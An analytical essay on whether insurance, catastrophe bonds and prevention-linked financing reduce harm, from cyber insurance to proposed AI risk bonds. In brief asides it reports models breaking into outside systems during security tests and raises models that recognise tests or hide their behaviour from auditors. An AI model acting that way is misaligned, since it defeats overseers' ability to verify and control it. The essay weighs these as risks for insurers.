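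Owners in all three states had insurance, so the study shows that pricing it by risk leads to fewer accidents than charging a flat fee, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. There is at least a theoretical case that insurance would make small firms more careful. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines don't do enough to prevent leaks at small firms, because those firms can be unable to pay them.

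Silent AI cover resembles the state funds because its price doesn't depend on the customer's safeguards. The Michigan result suggests that replacing silent cover with cover priced by risk could prevent some accidents, provided businesses buy the new policies, which Michigan's tank owners had to do.

### Monitored drivers

Some car insurers offer a discount to customers who let a device record how they drive. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) found that customers of a large American insurer who volunteered became 30% safer while they were monitored. Safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer, so monitoring explains only part of the difference in accidents between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, a summary by the National Bureau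 of Economic Research.

Suppose, for example, that unmonitored drivers have 10 accidents per 100 drivers a year, and that volunteers would have had 8 without the device. If monitoring cuts the volunteers' accidents by 30%, they have 5.6. Comparing the two groups would suggest that monitoring prevented 4.4 accidents per 100 drivers, but it prevented only 2.4. The remaining difference of 2 exists because the volunteers would have had fewer accidents anyway.

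The 30% figure applies to volunteers during monitoring, so it doesn't show how reluctant drivers would respond or whether the volunteers' habits lasted. The insurer also had to offer large discounts to get people to take part. Jin and Vasserman estimate that a rule letting customers take their data to rival insurers would reduce monitoring, because the insurer would gain less from collecting it. An insurer could likewise have less reason to pay for monitoring AI agents if it had to share what it learned.

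### Claims files in anaesthesia

Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists to start the Closed Claims Project, which studies insurers' files on past claims to find out what goes wrong. According to Trout and colleagues, the project produced recommended practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them had their premiums cut by 15% to 25%. Patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

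This improvement is much larger than Michigan's, but it is weaker evidence about insurers because there is no comparison group. Operating theatres also got better equipment in those decades, including the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in a patient's blood. Doctors also had their own reasons to prevent deaths. The insurers' most distinctive contribution was probably the files, which brought together records of rare accidents from many hospitals. The figures don't show how much the discounts added, since anaesthetists could have learned from the findings without a discount.

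Before-and-after figures from other industries have the same weakness. American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers liable and insurers sent inspectors into factories, but the machinery was also improving. The evidence on car design is more specific. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of that drop to design changes prompted by ratings from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

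### Low loss ratios in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest case to AI because it also covers damage done through software, and the threats change from year to year. Trout and colleagues look for evidence of prevention in insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $60 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60%.

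Trout and colleagues' data cover the 20 largest cyber insurance groups reporting to American regulators from 2018 to 2024. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market average. The gap between their ratios and those of the worst quarter of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware (software that locks a company's data until it pays). The gap narrowed again after insurers raised premiums. Trout and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that disciplined underwriting and help with security led to fewer and smaller claims.

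Some of this gap would exist even if all the insurers were equally good, because the study ranks them by the same loss ratios it then compares. If 20 identical insurers' loss ratios varied only by luck, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the lowest five would average about 49 points below the highest five. A bad year that raised the standard deviation to 30 points would widen the gap to about 73. Nobody knows how much of the real variation was luck, but luck alone could produce a similar pattern. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers did best year after year. Trout and colleagues do name two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, that report low loss ratios and combine insurance with security services.

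A genuinely low loss ratio doesn't have to mean less harm, either. An insurer that starts at 60% could reach 40% in any of these ways:

| What changes | Premiums | Claims | Total harm from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers improve their security | $100 million | $40 million | Falls by $20 million |
| The insurer raises prices by half | $150 million | $60 million | No change |
| The insurer swaps risky customers for safer ones | $100 million | $40 million | No change |
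| The insurer stops covering a third of losses | $100 million | $40 million | No change |

Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing can't explain all of the differences between insurers, and they credit the choice of customers, compulsory security measures and advice. But choosing safer customers only moves losses elsewhere, unless the companies turned away improve their security to get cover. Trout gives another explanation for cyber insurers' profits. Insurers can predict total claims fairly well from customers' size and industry, even when they price individual precautions badly, so they can make money without preventing any attacks.

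The other main evidence is a survey of German businesses, which Trout and colleagues cite from a report by Allianz Commercial. Insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This is better evidence than a loss ratio because it measures losses without dividing them by premiums. But insurers chose which companies to cover, and those companies chose to buy insurance, so they may have been improving their security anyway. To separate the effect of insurance from the effect of this selection, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after an insurer required a safeguard.

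Cyber insurers have begun to demand more of their customers. Trout describes a consensus on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which watches computers for signs of an attack. Many insurers also scan customers' systems continuously and offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. These measures plausibly prevent some attacks, though we can't tell how many from the loss ratios.

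Insurers' stake in cyber security is still small. When a company has cyber insurance, the policy covers 28% of its losses in the average breach. If better security cut the annual chance of a $10 million breach by 10 percentage points, it would save an average of $1 million a year, and $280,000 of that would go to the insurer. Across the economy, insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses.

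### Questionnaires and price competition

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base their doubts about AI liability insurance on the record of cyber insurance. They were writing just after California passed a law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards but caps penalties at $1 million.

Cyber insurers used annual questionnaires with yes-or-no questions, so they learned little about how well a safeguard worked, and the answers soon went out of date. Some answers, like those about multi-factor authentication, were wrong from the start. A questionnaire like this can affect who gets cover and at what price while leaving security almost unchanged.

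Competition made it hard for any one insurer to demand more security from its customers. If one insurer requires $30,000 of security work in return for a $20,000 discount, customers can go to a rival that requires none. Trout and colleagues accept this criticism, but they think insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier, and lessened the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021, if reinsurers and industry bodies had pressed them all to adopt minimum requirements. Their argument supports coordination among AI insurers, but it also implies that an ordinary competitive market did too little.

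### Secret forensic reports

After a breach, a company with cyber insurance can call a hotline, and the insurer provides a lawyer known as a breach coach. The lawyer brings in forensic investigators to find out how the attackers got in. Because the investigators work for the lawyer, the company can argue in court that their findings are confidential. Some lawyers have kept findings even from the company, which Trout says they did to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

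An insurer can have a financial reason to keep a breach report secret. Say a full report would help the company cut its chance of another $20 million breach over the next year from 10% to 5%, which is worth $1 million. If the report would also add $3 million to the damages that courts are likely to award for the first breach, an insurer that covers both the damages and any new breach saves $2 million by keeping it secret. Secrecy would deny that $3 million to people the company had already harmed, and it would leave a higher chance of another breach that causes new harm. Other companies with the same weakness would also lose the chance to learn from the report.

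Trout proposes legislation as the remedy. Laws that required companies to disclose breaches left them with less to gain from secrecy, and Trout says the companies and their insurers then turned back to reducing harm. Trout and colleagues also want AI insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. That report might become evidence in a lawsuit the insurer would have to pay for, so Trout and colleagues ask governments to change the rules on what companies must hand over in court.

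AI companies may face the same temptation. A log of an agent's actions could help other businesses prevent a similar accident, but it could also be evidence that the company had ignored a warning. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents in some cases, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

### Ransom payments

Insurance against crime can also encourage criminals, an effect that economists call third-party moral hazard. If restoring a company's systems would cost $3 million and the attackers demand a $1 million ransom, an insurer that covers both saves $2 million by paying the ransom. The payment makes the next attack more attractive, but the insurer may not cover the next victim. A company known to have insurance may look like a better target.

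Trout and colleagues cite this as one reason scholars doubt that cyber insurance reduces harm overall. It matters less for an AI agent's accidental mistakes, such as inventing a refund policy, because the agent doesn't make more of them when its owner buys insurance. It could matter a great deal when criminals use AI to attack insured companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse.

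### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Legal scholars debated insurers' effect on safety long before AI. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of what regulators and courts do. To price and manage risk, insurers have to judge which safety measures are worthwhile, monitor customers' behavior, and investigate accidents. Trout recounts that supporters of this view cite insurers that enforced private safety codes, paid for research, and lobbied for stricter laws.

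Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) with cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers, failed to cooperate, or encouraged box-ticking that reduced liability without reducing danger. Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but disagree about how often and by how much. Trout complains that both sides, Trout included, had mostly collected examples. Neither set of examples is a fair sample, so counting successes and failures wouldn't settle the question.

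In reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout argues that cyber insurers have recently begun to overcome their lack of information, mainly through continuous scanning. This is a fair answer to the complaint about questionnaires, but it describes insurers' practices without showing how many breaches they prevent.

Trout's other reply holds even if insurers can't see a customer's precautions. If premiums rise with the scale on which a company deploys AI, each expansion costs more, which may discourage the riskiest growth. However, a careful company would pay the same as a careless one, as Michigan's tank owners did before 1995, so this kind of insurance could slow the spread of dangerous systems without making any of them safer.

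### Which conditions AI meets

Insurers have succeeded most clearly with safeguards they could measure. An underwriter could price a fuel tank by its age and whether it had double walls, and a device could record how someone drove. Some AI safeguards are just as easy to describe, such as a spending limit or a rule that keeps an agent away from bank credentials. But insurers have no similar feature to check that would show whether a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

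Losses were also frequent enough for insurers to learn from. In the early 1990s, Michigan had more than six leaks a year for every 100 sites, and car accidents are common. Heavily used AI agents also make everyday mistakes often enough, but an escaped model that causes $500 million of damage would be too rare. Trout thinks frequent losses aren't necessary, because insurers take the most care over rare catastrophes, as they do in nuclear power. That requires an insurer to have a lot of money at stake, and the largest policies written specifically for AI cover at most $50 million.

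Verification is AI's weakest point in this comparison. State inspectors in Michigan and Illinois visited 30% to 40% of tanks each year, and owners had to report leaks promptly. An AI insurer can audit an agent and read its logs, but getting continuous data from model providers is still only a proposal. For the leading developers, an insurer could check that a test network has no internet connection, but would have much more trouble confirming that a model isn't hiding what it would do outside the test.

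AI also changes faster than fuel tanks or cars. Steel corrodes at a fairly predictable rate, so a tank's age remained a good guide to its risk for decades. Trout and colleagues see AI's speed as an advantage. They put the cycle of developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use at about eight months, compared with ten years for cars. Insurers could find out sooner which safeguards work, but they would also have to check more often that existing safeguards still work on new models.

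## Catastrophe bonds for data centres and for harm caused by AI

The largest data centres and the largest AI accidents both exceed what insurers are willing to cover. A catastrophe bond can raise the missing money from investors, mostly specialist funds and other institutions. Investors held $65.6 billion of these bonds at the end of June 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) from Artemis, a trade publication that follows the market. More than 99% of the money raised from April to June covers property against natural disasters.

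### How a bond works

In December 2025, the insurer Beazley, which also backs the ElevenLabs policy, sold a $300 million bond to protect itself against very large cyber losses. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* gives the terms, which work like this:

1. Beazley, the sponsor, has a special company in Bermuda, PoleStar Re, issue the bond.
2. Investors pay PoleStar Re $300 million. It holds this money as collateral, normally in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
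3. Beazley pays PoleStar Re a premium until the end of 2028. Investors receive it as a coupon, on top of whatever the collateral earns.
4. If one cyber event costs Beazley more than $500 million, it meets the trigger, and PoleStar Re pays Beazley out of the collateral.
5. When the bond ends, investors get back whatever is left.

Investors could choose between three classes, which lose money at different points.

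| Class | Size | Range of Beazley's losses covered | Expected loss per year | Coupon | Coupon divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

After an $800 million event, Class C investors would lose all their money, Class B investors would lose half, and Class A investors would lose nothing. Beazley would receive $110 million.

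Beazley pays about $25 million a year for cover with an expected payout of less than $4 million, which is a very high loading even for a catastrophe bond. Artemis reported that the Lloyd's insurer Oak Re sold a natural catastrophe bond in mid-2026 with a 7% coupon, about twice the expected loss of 3.29%. Investors usually want more for a risk that is new or hard to model.

### What sets off a payout

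Beazley's bond pays according to the sponsor's actual losses. Payouts on other bonds depend on an independent firm's estimate of losses across the insurance industry, or on a measured event such as an earthquake of a certain strength.

| Trigger | What releases the money | Share of bonds sold, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | The sponsor's own losses pass a set amount | 81% |
| Industry loss | All insurers' estimated losses pass a set amount | 15% |
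| Measured event | A reading such as wind speed passes a set level | Just over 3% |

A catastrophe bond triggered by a measured event can pay out within days, because nobody has to wait for claims. But the trigger may not match the actual loss, a danger that investors and insurers call basis risk.

In March 2026, the reinsurer Hannover Re raised $35 million of cover against outages at cloud providers through a catastrophe bond. Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* describes it as the third bond ever to cover such outages specifically. Hannover Re sponsored the other two as well. The bond pays out after sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in certain American and European regions, according to *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* by Parametrix, the firm that designed the trigger. Investors paid 93 cents for each dollar they will get back in April 2027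 if there is no such outage, a return of about 7.5%.

The two earlier bonds, which never paid out, could pay only if an outage lasted more than 24 hours. Hannover Re would therefore have received nothing for a 20-hour outage, even if it had cost the company $100 million, but could have received money for a 30-hour outage that hardly affected its customers.

The choice of trigger also affects prevention. Suppose a severe tornado has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to a data centre, and stronger roofs would limit the damage to $600 million. The owner sponsors a $400 million bond and has no other insurance. If the trigger is wind speed at the site, the owner receives $400 million with or without the stronger roofs, and keeps the whole $4 million a year that the roofs save on average. If the bond covers actual losses between $600 million and $1 billion, investors get that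 saving, and the owner gains from the roofs only if the coupon falls.

Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard as low and basis risk as high for bonds with a measured trigger. But such a bond encourages prevention only if its sponsor can prevent the loss. Amazon neither pays for Hannover Re's cloud bond nor collects from it, so it doesn't save on the coupon by making outages rarer.

### Storms and earthquakes at data centres

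These bonds are easier to use for natural disasters, because specialist firms already model the damage that storms and earthquakes do to buildings. Even so, nobody appears to have issued a catastrophe bond solely for data centres. Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news*, a running collection with items up to October 2026, describes such bonds as "being discussed and designed", mainly for earthquakes and hurricanes. In June, Kelly Kinzer of Zurich told Bloomberg that the market was "not there today", but expected such deals to become more necessary as projects grow (Claims Journal, *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization*, 2026).

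Insurers have mostly found the extra money through reinsurance. Aon arranged what it calls the first reinsurance treaty specifically for data centres, with up to $5 billion of capital behind one insurer, according to Artemis. Zurich obtained a $1 billion quota share (Evans, 2026, *Zurich secures $1bn data centre quota share*). Under a quota share, reinsurers take a fixed proportion of both premiums and losses.

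Investors are interested but have practical objections. Artemis' *Investors show huge interest in data centre risk* quotes Dinesh Pawar of Twelve Securis, a fund manager that specialises in insurance risk. The firm's models and procedures suit hurricanes and earthquakes, and Pawar questioned whether it was worth building new ones for what might be a single holding, unless deals were regular. Pawar also called lost income a potential "big elephant in the room", and warned that a major outage could reduce the value of the shares and debt of the technology companies involved. Many investors buy catastrophe bonds because hurricanes don't have that effect on shares and debt.

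Selling a standard product is one way to make the modelling worthwhile. In July, the consultancy Oliver Wyman proposed standard triggers based on measurements, and bonds that cover a portfolio of sites (Willard, 2026, *Standardised parametric triggers & portfolio aggregation to drive ILS into digital infrastructure*). A portfolio spreads the risk only if the sites are far apart, and developers are building many of them close together. On 1 December, *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* (Willard, 2026) still listed pricing and concentration as unresolved.

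### Why no bond covers harm caused by AI

Nobody appears to have issued a catastrophe bond for harm caused by AI systems either. Beazley's bond might pay for a wave of AI-assisted hacking, but only because Beazley insures businesses against hacking in general. Leung and colleagues considered six ways to share the losses from a failure of a widely used model, and expect bonds to be the fifth to appear. They identify the lack of an accepted trigger as the obstacle.

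Hurricanes start outside the insurance market and do more damage the higher their measured strength, but there is no agreed scale for how bad a faulty update to an AI model is. Leung and colleagues suggest a few events that a contract might measure, such as an outage or a provider's decision to withdraw a new version, but doubt that these would closely match insured losses. An outage may cost little if customers can switch to another model, and a subtle error in a model's answers could do damage for weeks without any outage.

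The recent break-ins during security tests show the same problem. A bond that paid whenever a model entered an outside system without permission could have paid for each of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, however little damage they did, but would have paid nothing when false statements made a company lose contracts. The developer also has more control over the trigger than any sponsor of a hurricane bond, because it influences whether a break-in happens and holds the logs that would prove it.

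### A coupon linked to safety

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a 2026 AI Frontiers article by Reti and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that AI developers sponsor bonds against catastrophes for which they might be liable, such as an AI-run cyberattack that damages the power grid. Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that depends on its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index, which independent assessors would produce from audits and safety tests. Safer developers would therefore pay less.

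Reti and Weil discuss three possible triggers for a payout. Court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be fast but might not indicate a real catastrophe. A threshold for AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes over who was to blame, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent harm, because a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with the others. In the short term they favour combining the first two, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court confirms liability before anyone is paid.

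They estimate an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Investors accepted a coupon of 10.5% on Beazley's Class C notes, which have a similar expected loss. The lower end of Reti and Weil's range therefore depends on investors treating AI catastrophes much like cyberattacks. That seems optimistic, because a specialist firm had modelled Beazley's risk, while the 2% figure for AI is a guess.

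If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. A single $500 million accident could use up all of it. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and more companies took part.

The incentive is also small at first. On $100 million of cover, a developer that improved its score enough to move from a 14% coupon to 10% would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil put leading developers' annual spending on safety and compliance in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The saving would be 2% of a $200 million budget, and a smaller share of a larger one. If each developer had $1 billion of cover, the same improvement would save it $40 million a year, which would be large enough to matter to its finance department.

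A small saving can still pay for a cheap safeguard. Suppose the index runs from 0 to 100 and the coupon falls evenly from 14% to 10% as the score rises. Each point is then worth $40,000 a year on $100 million of cover. The separate test network, which costs $1.2 million, would pay for itself over a three-year bond if it added ten points to the score. How many points it added would depend on the index's designers. Unlike a storm bond in North Carolina, the proposal does not require a developer to spend money on safety.

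Few developers would have a strong reason to sponsor the bond voluntarily. A developer that could easily pay $100 million in damages gains little from spending $10 million a year on cover that would pay out an average of $2 million a year, and one with too few assets to pay damages has little reason to buy cover at all.

### Triggers written by developers

A separate proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would have each developer supply the missing trigger. Before selling the bonds, the developer would define the bad outcome that releases the money, such as a system that keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Auditors would rate the developer's risk management and the credibility of the trigger. If the outcome occurred, the investors' money would directly compensate victims.

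The proposal includes a formal model of the yield. Let Z be the system's effect on the world, with negative values for harm. Investors lose everything if Z falls to a threshold τ or below. They believe that Z follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with mean μ and spread s, so they put the chance of a payout at

q = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Investors buy the bond until it is exactly as attractive as a safe asset. If the safe asset turns each dollar into r dollars, the bond has to turn it into R dollars when there is no payout, where

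R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − q·e^(ar))]

and a measures how strongly investors dislike risk. With a at 2 and a safe return of 4% (so r is 1.04), a 2% chance of a payout requires about 7.7 percentage points of extra return. A 1% chance requires about 3.7 points. Halving the chance therefore saves the developer about $4 million a year on a $100 million bond. If investors put the chance above 12.5%, they won't buy at any yield.

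A developer can halve the chance by making its system safer, which raises μ. It can also disclose more about how the system behaves, which reduces s. In this example, investors would halve their estimate if disclosure narrowed the spread by about 15%. The model assumes that disclosure makes investors more certain without making them more pessimistic, so it gives no reason for a developer with alarming test results to publish them.

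Under the same formula, a developer that writes its own trigger can also halve the chance of a payout by lowering τ, so that only a worse disaster counts. It then saves the same $4 million without preventing any harm. The proposal's supporters expect investors to demand a higher yield if a trigger is too narrow, but in their own model investors accept a lower yield because they are less likely to lose their money. Investors might worry about a vague trigger, but they would welcome a clear one that almost never pays out. The auditors, or someone else, would need to insist on a trigger that covers the harm victims might suffer.

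### Collateral, correlation and inspection

Both proposals use full collateral, which is expensive. To cover 100 unrelated companies for $100 million each, bonds would tie up $10 billion. If each company had a 2% chance of a total loss in a year, an insurer with $700 million could pay every claim in all but about one year in a thousand. But the insurer's advantage disappears if the losses aren't independent. If all 100 companies relied on the same faulty model, the insurer could fail when victims needed the money, while the bonds' collateral would still be there.

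Investors could also lose money on an AI bond and on their shares at the same time. Reti and Weil accept that a catastrophe large enough to trigger the bond would probably hit AI shares too, and suggest that investors bet against technology shares as a hedge. This could work for a hedge fund, but investors would expect the coupon to cover the cost of the hedge. It would be less useful to Pawar's clients, who want an investment that doesn't depend on the stock market.

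A developer might raise its index score by preparing for the tests instead of becoming safer. Supporters of AI risk bonds propose that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, bar them from selling advice to the developers they audit, and pick some audits at random for outside review. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest, but they wouldn't help an auditor if the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

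Investors are unlikely to carry out their own inspections. If 20 funds each held $5 million of a $100 million bond, an inspection that halved a 2% expected loss would save $1 million a year in total, but only $50,000 for each fund. A property insurer such as FM, which often covers a whole site, has much more to gain. Reti and Weil would have investors rely on published audits and the index, much as other bond buyers rely on credit ratings, so the pressure to prevent accidents would depend on the quality of the index.

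### What a bond's price would reveal

A bond's coupon is a poor guide to the size of its risk. Beazley's Class A notes and Oak Re's natural catastrophe bond both pay 7%, but the modelled expected loss is four times as high for Oak Re's bond. An AI bond with a 10% coupon would have an expected loss of about 1.2% a year at Beazley's ratio of expected loss to coupon, and about 4.7% at Oak Re's.

Coupons also depend on investor demand. Beazley first offered its Class C notes at 10.75% to 11.75%. It eventually paid 10.5% and increased the whole deal from $200 million to $300 million, with no reported change in the risk.

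Comparisons between developers could be more useful. If two developers sold bonds at the same time with the same trigger and length, and one had to pay three percentage points more, investors would probably consider that developer riskier. The comparison fails if each developer writes its own trigger, which is another reason to use standard ones.

If a bond's coupon is linked to an index, later trading could show whether investors believe the index. Suppose a better score cut a developer's coupon from 14% to 10% with two years left, but investors thought the risk was unchanged. They would pay about 7 or 8 cents less for each dollar of the bond's face value to make up for the lost income. A regulator could treat that price drop as a reason to examine the new score.

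Reti and Weil argue that if an AI catastrophe bond failed to sell, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But funds may also turn down a bond because modelling the risk is too much work for an occasional deal. This is partly why they have been slow to take on storm risk at data centres, which they understand far better than harm caused by AI. A regulator would therefore have to ask the funds whether they had found the AI risk too high or had never tried to estimate it.

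## Financing contracts that set money aside for prevention

Beazley's cyber bond pays out after a disaster but doesn't help prevent one. In February 2025, an insurer in North Carolina sold the first catastrophe bond that also sets money aside for prevention, in this case stronger roofs.

### North Carolina's roof bond

The state created the North Carolina Insurance Underwriting Association (NCIUA) to cover coastal homes that private insurers turn down. Its $600 million bond, Cape Lookout Re, covers hurricanes and other named storms for three years. According to Artemis' *NCIUA secures its largest cat bond at $600m*, investors start to lose money if a year's storm losses pass $2.8 billion and lose their whole investment at $3.4 billion. They earn 6.9% a year for taking on a modelled expected loss of 2.24%.

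NCIUA pays an extra 0.35%, or $2.1 million a year, into a separate account for prevention. At the end of each year, the money goes to either NCIUA or the investors, depending on whether losses have reached 60% of the level at which the bond starts to pay, according to Artemis' *NCIUA’s recent catastrophe bond included integrated disaster-resilience feature*.

| Storm losses in the year | Who gets the $2.1 million | Investors' $600 million |
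|---|---|---|
| Below $1.68 billion | NCIUA, to spend on roofs | Safe |
| $1.68 billion to $2.8 billion | Investors | Safe |
| Above $2.8 billion | Investors | Partly or wholly lost |

This gives investors a small consolation in a bad year, but the account then pays for no roofs after a year in which thousands of people may need new ones. The timing is awkward because, as Kousky and You (2026) point out in *The Role of Insurance in Funding and Financing Resilience*, stronger construction almost always costs less during rebuilding than as a later upgrade. NCIUA has a separate scheme that since 2017 has offered up to $5,000 after a claim for rebuilding to the stronger standard.

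### Whose money it is

Accounts of the bond differ on who pays the $2.1 million. Hintze (2025), in *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds*, says investors pay it, and CBS News' *Catastrophe bond investors betting on disasters are helping make insurance affordable* also presents the roof money as part of investors' proceeds. But Artemis, as well as Kousky and You, describe the mechanism in more detail and say that NCIUA pays it. So NCIUA gets its own money back with interest in a quiet year and has to spend it on roofs, but loses the money in a bad year.

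The account could still bring in new money indirectly, if investors accepted a lower return because they liked the roofs. Artemis understood that the feature had helped the sale, and NCIUA raised $600 million after asking for $350 million. But the saving appears small. A bond that NCIUA sold in 2024 without the feature paid 3.125 times its expected loss, and the 2025 bond paid 3.08 times. At the 2024 ratio, the 2025 bond would have paid 7% instead of 6.9%. Even if the feature caused the whole difference, it saved NCIUA $600,000 a year, less than a third of what NCIUA puts into the account. The comparison may slightly understate the feature's effect, because Hintze reports that investors had begun to demand higher returns after two large hurricanes in autumn 2024.

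NCIUA issued another $600 million bond with a roof account in March 2026. Artemis' *NCIUA secures upsized $600m Cape Lookout Re 2026-1 cat bond* reports two classes of $300 million each, one paying 5.25% against an expected loss of 2.04% and the other paying 6% against 2.37%. Both pay about 2.5 times the expected loss, well below the ratio in 2025. The roof account can't explain that fall, since the 2025 bond had one too. More likely, investors had become willing to accept lower returns for storm risk in general.

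The sums are also small compared with what NCIUA already spends. At $10,000 a grant, $2.1 million pays for 210 roofs a year, while NCIUA added more than 6,000 in 2025, according to Carrier Management. It has paid for most of the programme from its surplus, which grew by $245 million in 2024 despite Hurricane Helene. Claims Journal (2025) reports that NCIUA wanted another source of money because a very severe storm season could force it to cut the grants. The bond doesn't solve that problem, because after such a season the money in the account goes to the investors.

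### What the roofs save

The roofs follow a standard called FORTIFIED, from the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), a research body that insurers support. Roofers use nails that grip better, strengthen the edges, and seal the layer under the roof covering so that rain stays out if the covering blows off. This adds roughly $3,400 to the price of an ordinary roof.

Researchers at North Carolina State University found 35% fewer hurricane claims and 23% less damage among homes with these roofs. WUNC's *NC's ‘insurer of last resort’ tries a new idea* (2024) applies the 23% to filed claims, which would mean total losses fall by about half. Kousky and You apply it to all buildings, which would mean total losses fall by only 23%. A study of Alabama claims after Hurricane Sally in 2020 found that FORTIFIED construction cut insured losses by 51% to 72%. Some of the benefit may come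 from having a new roof of any kind, unless the comparison homes had equally new ones.

NCIUA expects to recoup $72 million over ten years, partly from lower claims but mostly from buying less reinsurance. By October 2025, it had spent more than $130 million on over 20,000 roofs, finished or in progress, according to UNC School of Law's *Historic $600 million insurance innovation links storm-resilient construction with financial markets* (2025). If the estimate covers all of those roofs, NCIUA will get back a little over half its money in ten years. The savings would just cover the extra cost of stronger materials, which comes to $68 million for 20,000 roofs at $3,400 each, but most of a $10,000 grant goes towards the ordinary cost of a new roof. NCIUA may have had to offer that much, because few homeowners bought the stronger roofs before it offered grants, and some thought the early offers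 were a scam.

NCIUA has a better reason than most insurers to pay for stronger roofs. It bears the first $1.65 billion of a year's losses from its own retained earnings, according to NCIUA's *2026 Risk Financing Structure* (2026), and many of its customers have no other insurer to go to. If a private insurer paid for a roof, the homeowner could switch companies the next year and a competitor would collect the savings. John Seo of Fermat Capital, a large buyer of catastrophe bonds, expects to see the feature mainly in state insurance pools, but his reason is that a stronger roof helps a homeowner move to cheaper private cover, which also relieves the state of the risk.

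Hannover Re, which helped arrange the North Carolina bond, has been discussing similar features with other clients. Artemis' *Hannover Re plans to further develop resiliency features in catastrophe bonds* mentions wildfires, earthquakes and floods as candidates.

### Bonds that pay for a project

The North Carolina bond is simpler than the "resilience bond" behind it, which Vajjhala and Rhodes (2015) proposed in *Leveraging Catastrophe Bonds* and in which a project's savings would pay for it. As Graham (2020) explains in *Betting on Resilience*, a city sells a catastrophe bond with a coupon based on the city's present risk, and borrows money separately to build, say, a seawall. When the wall is finished, the coupon falls by an amount fixed in advance, and the city uses the saving to repay the loan.

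Suppose the city sells a $200 million bond with a 3% expected loss and a coupon of three times that, or 9%. If the wall halves the risk, the coupon drops to 4.5% and the city saves $9 million a year. A $100 million wall would take eleven years to pay off. Catastrophe bonds typically last three years, so the city would have to sell four in a row at similar prices, and whoever lent the $100 million would have to believe the city could do that.

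Artemis wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet issued a resilience bond in this original form. Graham calls a $700 million bond that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development issued in 2019 a resilience bond, but it was an ordinary bond whose proceeds went to climate projects. Most bonds that issuers now call resilience bonds are of this kind, according to the Wheeler Institute's *Resilience Bonds*. Their investors lend money for prevention, but they lose money in a flood only if the borrower defaults. Cape Lookout Re is closer to the original form, because its price resets each year to reflect how NCIUA's exposure changes as homeowners install stronger roofs.

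In 2018, the nonprofit Blue Forest launched the first Forest Resilience Bond to pay for thinning trees and controlled burning in California's Tahoe National Forest. Investors lent $4 million, half at 4% a year and half at 1%. One investor was CSAA, an insurer with thousands of customers in the area. The local water agency, which has hydropower plants that a large fire could damage, agreed to pay $300,000 a year for five years. A state grant supplied another $2.6 million, according to the Nicholas Institute's *The Yuba Project Forest Resilience Bond*.

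Investors in the Forest Resilience Bond got their money back in 2023 with the returns they expected. The Green Finance Institute's *Forest Resilience Bond* reports that 2,675 acres were restored. The plan was for 7,000 acres, according to the Nicholas Institute, though the two figures may have been counted differently. Blue Forest has since arranged several more of these bonds. The Plumas Sun's *Forest resilience bond finances restoration activities* (2025) announced one whose partners include the electricity company PG&E.

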